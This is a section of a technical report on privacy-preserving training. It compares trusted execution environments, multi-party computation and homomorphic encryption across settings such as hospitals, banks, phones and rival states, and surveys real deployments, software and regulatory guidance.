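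## Which mechanism suits which setting?

Data owners should decide whom they trust before they compare speeds, because one owner's objection can rule out even the fastest mechanism. Dang and colleagues similarly conclude that, in distributed training generally, the right defence depends on whether the central server is trustworthy, merely curious or partly compromised.

Data owners whose records are split horizontally and who are willing to share model weights can avoid most of this choice, because they can train locally and protect only the step that sums their updates.

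### Six questions, in order

1. Does every owner accept the chip maker and the company that hosts the machine? If so, the owners should use a TEE, which runs ordinary software and makes training on protected GPUs at most about half as long again. They have to accept the host's technicians too, because anyone who can open the server can attack it.
2. Are there independent operators who won't collude? MPC needs at least two computing parties, though the owners can run the servers themselves. Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, call this the hardest barrier to using MPC. They work on Divvi Up, a service that adds up measurements from apps. Owners who can't find such operators can use HE with a threshold key, which needs only one server.
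3. How large is the model? HE and MPC both cope with a logistic regression or a network of a few thousand weights. Fine-tuning an adapter on a mid-sized public model takes hours under MPC and days under HE. With billions of weights, neither is practical.
4. How good is the network between the computing parties? For a similar fine-tuning step, MPC took a tenth of HE's time on a LAN and about the same time on a WAN.
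5. Can the owners stay online? Hospitals can, but phones can't. Owners can leave after uploading their data to a TEE, to outside MPC servers or to an HE server that bootstraps alone. A collective refresh under a threshold key needs the key holders online throughout.
6. How long must the data stay secret? An HE server can store ciphertexts for decades and wait for a better attack. Shares in an honest-majority protocol reveal nothing once enough operators have deleted theirs. Two-party MPC without a dealer is closer to HE, because the parties produce their triples with encryption and either one can store the messages.

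### Three hospitals with a logistic regression

The hospitals should run MPC among themselves, with a server in each hospital and a three-party protocol that checks for cheating. Their model is so small that a pass over the data would take about a minute or less with any of the mechanisms, so they can choose the arrangement that requires the least trust. With MPC they don't have to trust a chip maker, cloud company or dealer, and no outside server keeps an encrypted copy of the patients' records.

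Any two hospitals could still pool their shares and read the third's records. If hospital A considers this a real risk, the three can use a protocol that protects A even when B and C collude. Even if that made training a hundred times slower than the two-server estimate of 5 to 10 seconds per pass on a WAN, a pass would take only 8 to 17 minutes.

If one hospital can't keep a server running and connected throughout training, threshold HE would be better, because the hospitals need to be online only to create the keys and to decrypt the final weights.

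Swiss hospitals have chosen threshold HE. Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and Raisaro (2021) described a system for medical data in *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption*, and the company Tune Insight sells software based on the same principle. Khalil (2023), in *Swiss startup Tune Insight bags $3.4m to develop healthcare security data application*, lists the university hospitals in Zurich, Lausanne and Bern as users. Tune Insight now says that all Swiss university hospitals have its software, and it lists feasibility checks and descriptive statistics first among the uses.

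Some Swiss hospitals still use a trusted broker. The Swiss Personalized Health Network (SPHN, 2025) describes a pilot in which two hospitals sent anonymised records to a secure research platform. SPHN's staff analysed the records there and gave the drug company Novartis only summary results. One hospital was the University Hospital Basel, which should be among Tune Insight's users. If the law allows it, a broker that every data owner trusts is simpler than any of the three mechanisms.

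### A bank and a telephone company

A bank holds transactions and knows which customers were victims of fraud. A telephone company holds call patterns for many of the same people. Before they can train a model on the combined columns, they have to find their common customers without showing each other their full lists.

Exchanging hashes of the phone numbers would not protect the lists. There are only about ten billion ten-digit numbers, so either company could hash them all and look up the other's entries. In a common alternative, each company converts its customers' phone numbers to code numbers using the same public method, raises them to a secret power, and sends the results to the other company, which raises them to its own secret power. The order of the two powers doesn't matter, so a customer on both lists has the same final number on both.

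In the example below, all arithmetic is modulo 23, the bank's secret exponent is 3 and the telephone company's is 5.

| List and customer | Code | After the list owner's exponent | After the other company's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, Ana | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Bank, Ben | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Telephone company, Ben | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Telephone company, Cleo | 13 | 4 | 18 |

Only Ben's final numbers match. With numbers of realistic size, neither company can work out the other's exponent, so the bank learns nothing about Cleo. However, a large quantum computer could recover the exponents, so a recorded exchange may not stay secret for decades.

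The bank also learns from the match that Ben is a customer of the telephone company. The companies can avoid this by matching inside MPC, which gives each of the bank's rows a secret bit m that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They then train on all the bank's rows with the gradient m(p − y)x, so unmatched customers contribute nothing. This takes one extra multiplication per customer in each pass.

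A TEE can do the matching with ordinary comparisons, as long as the program hides its memory accesses. The messaging app Signal does this to find which of a user's contacts also use Signal. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, Signal concluded that cryptographic methods would be too slow and expensive for its number of users.

The two companies should use MPC, with each running one server. Federated averaging doesn't work with a vertical split, where each company holds different columns for the same customers. Each company's shares are safe as long as it guards its own machine, so they need no outside server, but they do need either an independent dealer to supply the multiplication triples or a slower protocol that produces them without one. For a million customers and 32 columns, a logistic regression needs about 5,000 rounds per pass over the data, which takes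 a little over three minutes on a WAN with a 40-millisecond delay. If the companies wanted a large model that reads whole transaction histories, they would need a TEE.

The nearest public trial involved only banks. Swift (2025), the network that carries payment messages between banks, trained a fraud model with 13 institutions using federated learning and privacy-enhancing technologies, which included confidential computing according to Google Cloud, a partner in the trial. The model found twice as many known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. But the ten million transactions were artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect real fraud. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

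### One owner who rents a computer

An owner who wants to fine-tune a small model may not need to rent a computer at all, because any model small enough to train under HE also fits on a single ordinary GPU. Without encryption, the fine-tuning run that would take FELID nearly nine days would take a few minutes on a data-centre GPU.

Renting a GPU makes sense if the owner has no suitable machine, or if a provider wants to keep the base model's weights secret. The rented GPU should be a protected one, because its TEE hides the records from the provider and can also hide the provider's weights from the owner.

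HE is the better choice if the owner won't trust any chip maker. It needs only one server, and the owner can keep the only key. In FELID, the server holds the base weights, so the provider doesn't have to hand them over. The owner still has to trust the server to do the agreed calculation, or pay another company to repeat it.

### Several companies and a model with billions of weights

These companies should use a TEE, preferably a single server with several protected GPUs. The protection adds little time to a training step, even for a model with 41 billion weights. By contrast, MPC took almost three days to fine-tune all of RoBERTa-large, which is about a hundredth of that size, on 32 film reviews.

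If one company rejects the trusted hardware and the data is split horizontally, each company can train an adapter on its own machines, and the companies can add up the updates using masks or a threshold key.

Raluca Ada Popa, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the confidential computing company Opaque, argues that trusted hardware is the practical choice for complex training. The first version of her article *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* made the stronger claim that hardware is "the only practical approach" for such work. She cites an estimate that training the image network VGG-16 under MPC could take years, and a database whose queries ran up to 10,000 times slower under MPC. She also argues that hardware is more convenient, because a confidential VM runs existing software unchanged, while a cryptographic system often needs a protocol designed for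 the task. When she looked into a few companies that advertise efficient MPC training, she found that they decrypt part of the data or process it in the clear.

Speed is a weaker argument for TEEs when the task is small. Popa judged MPC too slow for training advanced models, even knowing about the GPU system Piranha. Since then, VeilTune has fine-tuned an adapter on 32 short texts in 2.5 hours. An organisation with a task that small may accept the wait, even though a TEE would be far faster.

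She argues that an attacker would have to get past the cloud company's ordinary defences and then attack the chip, and she knew of no case where both had happened. This assumes that the cloud company means well and runs its data centre competently. Many owners will accept that assumption, but it leaves them with no protection against the company's own technicians, who could attach one of the cheap memory devices from 2025 and 2026.

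In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new side channels and argue that data should stay safe even when a TEE fails. They work at Google, which uses TEEs heavily, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. But their remedy, a layer of encryption inside the TEE, only adds up numbers and can't yet train a model, so Popa's conclusion still holds for models with billions of weights. She considers both approaches ready for simple workloads.

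### Millions of phones

Phones are difficult to train on because they are only available intermittently. In Google's older federated learning system, a phone had to be on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged while it computed a gradient. Secure aggregation also required it to stay connected for several rounds of messages.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) reports that aggregation under MPC also scales poorly and is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which an attacker creates fake participants. If 6,499 phones in a group of 6,500 are fake, the attacker can subtract their updates from the total and read the one real update.

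Google now trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in TEEs. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how the system works:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the Python training program and hashes of the software that will run it.
2. Each phone checks that the policy is in the log, encrypts its training examples and uploads them once. The key comes from a service that itself runs in TEEs.
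3. The key service gives the decryption key only to TEEs that run the software named in the policy, and only for a limited time.
4. One TEE runs the program and passes parts of the work to others after checking their attestations.
5. The program adds the noise for differential privacy and releases only the resulting models.

The phones used to send only gradients but now upload their training data in encrypted form, so protecting the data depends more on the hardware. In return, far more phones can take part. To train a Japanese model, the old system needed 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

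The new system also needs less noise because it can spread contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a single phone could contribute up to eight times in the old system but only three times in the new one. For the same privacy guarantee, the noise multiplier σ fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model from the new system matched the current one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Daly and colleagues report a privacy budget one third the size, but in a different measure from ε. Under the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻⁵, ε falls from 6.1 to about 3.4, less than a twofold improvement.

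The key service also prevents the rewinding attack that threatens other TEEs. Suppose a run releases a model after round 200 and crashes in round 206. It can restart only from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205. If it could restart from an earlier state, the operator could get the same model again with fresh noise and average the noise away.

So far the system has trained models with up to 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs. All the measurements come from Google's own team, although outsiders can inspect the published programs.

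For training on phones, TEEs with differential privacy are the best choice. For simple counts and sums, two MPC servers run by separate operators are enough. TEEs would no longer be the best choice for training if users didn't want to trust Google, which runs the data centre and whose staff can reach the machines. The phones would then have to compute gradients themselves and use secure aggregation, which limits the size of the model. Gascón and Raykova's protocol removes one obstacle to this, because each phone sends a single message and small committees of phones help to decrypt only the noisy total.

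### Rival states with no common hardware vendor

Two rival states may not agree on any chip maker or cloud company, and neither will trust the other's software. Each should run one party of an MPC protocol that is secure against cheating by the other side, using hardware of its own choosing and its own implementation of a published design. As Popa points out, attacks the other side carries out on its own servers then don't matter, because the protocol is designed to stay secure even if those servers are malicious.

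This limits the states to small models, such as regressions on tables of moderate size. Known projects of this kind compute answers rather than train models. Khan and colleagues mention that satellite operators have used MPC to calculate the chance of a collision without revealing their orbits. Martindale and colleagues suggest that nuclear inspectors could get a single answer, such as yes or no, from data that a plant's operator won't show them.

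Neither state would trust the other's dealer, so they have to make their own multiplication triples with encryption. Each can store the encrypted messages, so a later attack on that encryption would expose the records. If a neutral body that both trust ran a third server, the states could use a faster honest-majority protocol and largely remove this risk.

The recommendation changes to HE if the states refuse to connect their secure networks. MPC needs thousands of rounds of messages, whereas HE needs only a few exchanges, which couriers could carry on disks. Each state could run the whole calculation on the same ciphertexts and help decrypt a result only if it matched its own, so neither could substitute a different ciphertext.

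### What organisations already run

Most large deployments compute statistics rather than train models. The Boston wage study, one of the best-known uses of MPC, only adds numbers, so it avoids the multiplications of secret values that make training so slow. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains that each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party gives the university only the sum of all the companies' random numbers, which is enough to calculate the overall pay gap. Massachusetts has chosen the university to extend the system to the whole state.

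In Divvi Up, an app splits each measurement into two shares and sends them to servers run by different organisations. The servers use cryptographic proofs to check that the values are well formed, then combine only the totals. Firefox uses the service to collect measurements that could otherwise reveal which websites people visit.

Google's first use of TEEs for analytics was to find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a later system in which a language model inside a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and only noisy counts leave the TEE.

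| Deployment | Mechanism | Date and scale | Did it train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston wage study | MPC | First round: 112,600 employees (Khan and colleagues). 2025 round: 125,000 records from 101 organisations (Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026)) | No |
| Divvi Up | MPC, two servers | Over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, up to July 2026 (Jones and Geoghegan) | No |
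| Swiss university hospitals | Threshold HE | Three hospitals by 2023 (Khalil), all of them according to Tune Insight | The first uses listed are feasibility checks and statistics |
| Gboard word search | TEE | March 2025: 3,600 Indonesian words in two days (Van Overveldt and Ramage) | No |
| Recorder transcripts | TEE | October 2025 (Lagzdin and Ramage) | No, it used an existing model |
| Gboard language models | TEE | September 2026: 17.8 million uploads for one model (Daly and colleagues) | Yes |
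| Swift fraud trial | Federated learning and other techniques | September 2025: 13 banks, 10 million artificial transactions (Swift) | Yes, on artificial data |

### Software and the people who can use it

Few MPC packages for training models are still maintained. Taubert and colleagues consider SPU the only MPC framework built for machine learning that its developers haven't abandoned, which would rule out CrypTen, the basis of VeilTune. Even SPU receives few updates, and some of its documentation isn't available in English. It can run any model written in JAX, a Python library, and using it requires little knowledge of cryptography. MP-SPDZ is harder to use, but it can train models and supports every type of adversary. The hospitals would need that broader support if they wanted protection against two colluding parties.

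For HE, Taubert and colleagues recommend Concrete-ML, which is well documented and actively maintained but doesn't support transformers. They tested it only for predictions. Training under CKKS usually requires adapting research code, such as Mihara's, or building on a general library like OpenFHE. Either way, the data owners need someone who can budget levels and choose secure parameters. But HE is easier to install than MPC because it needs only one server.

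A TEE requires the least change to the training program but still needs a security specialist. Popa warns that besides starting a confidential VM, somebody has to set up attestation, distribute keys and define who may see which results. Her company, Opaque, sells software for this, so she has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the flaws in attested TLS show that even large companies get it wrong. Google has open-sourced the code for its own system, including the key service.

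Organisations no longer need a cryptographer to compute simple sums over sensitive data, but no comparable tools exist for training models. For sums, Divvi Up uses a protocol called DAP with a fixed set of reviewed calculations, and its server software, Janus, is open source. Jones and Geoghegan add that users still need to understand differential privacy and experiment design.

### What regulators and standards bodies say

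Regulators treat the three mechanisms as safeguards and don't exempt their users from data protection law. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office covered all three in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies. Under that guidance, organisations that use them still need a lawful basis for processing personal data.

The European Data Protection Board's 2021 recommendations on sending personal data outside the EU come closest to distinguishing between the mechanisms. The board accepts splitting data between processors in different countries, as MPC does, if the authorities there couldn't put the parts back together. It found no effective technical safeguard for cases where a cloud company in a country with excessive surveillance powers needs the data in cleartext. A TEE doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the program inside it reads cleartext but the cloud company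 shouldn't be able to. In a 2024 opinion, the board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, however the training was protected.

Standards are more advanced for MPC than for training under HE. ISO/IEC published the first part of its MPC standard in 2023, and the internet standards body IETF is working on DAP. The US standards agency NIST published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy in 2025. It was also preparing a call for threshold schemes, including fully homomorphic encryption, to collect designs for study rather than to approve one.

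Suppliers are sometimes more confident about compliance than regulators are. In EPFL's *Software that orchestrates secure and compliant data collaborations*, the head of Tune Insight says that the company's system keeps organisations compliant with European data protection law, and the article explains that the data never leave their owners. The Swedish regulator was more cautious about the heart failure pilot because the providers shared model weights. Encrypting the weights during training would have removed much of that concern, but it would still apply to the finished model.
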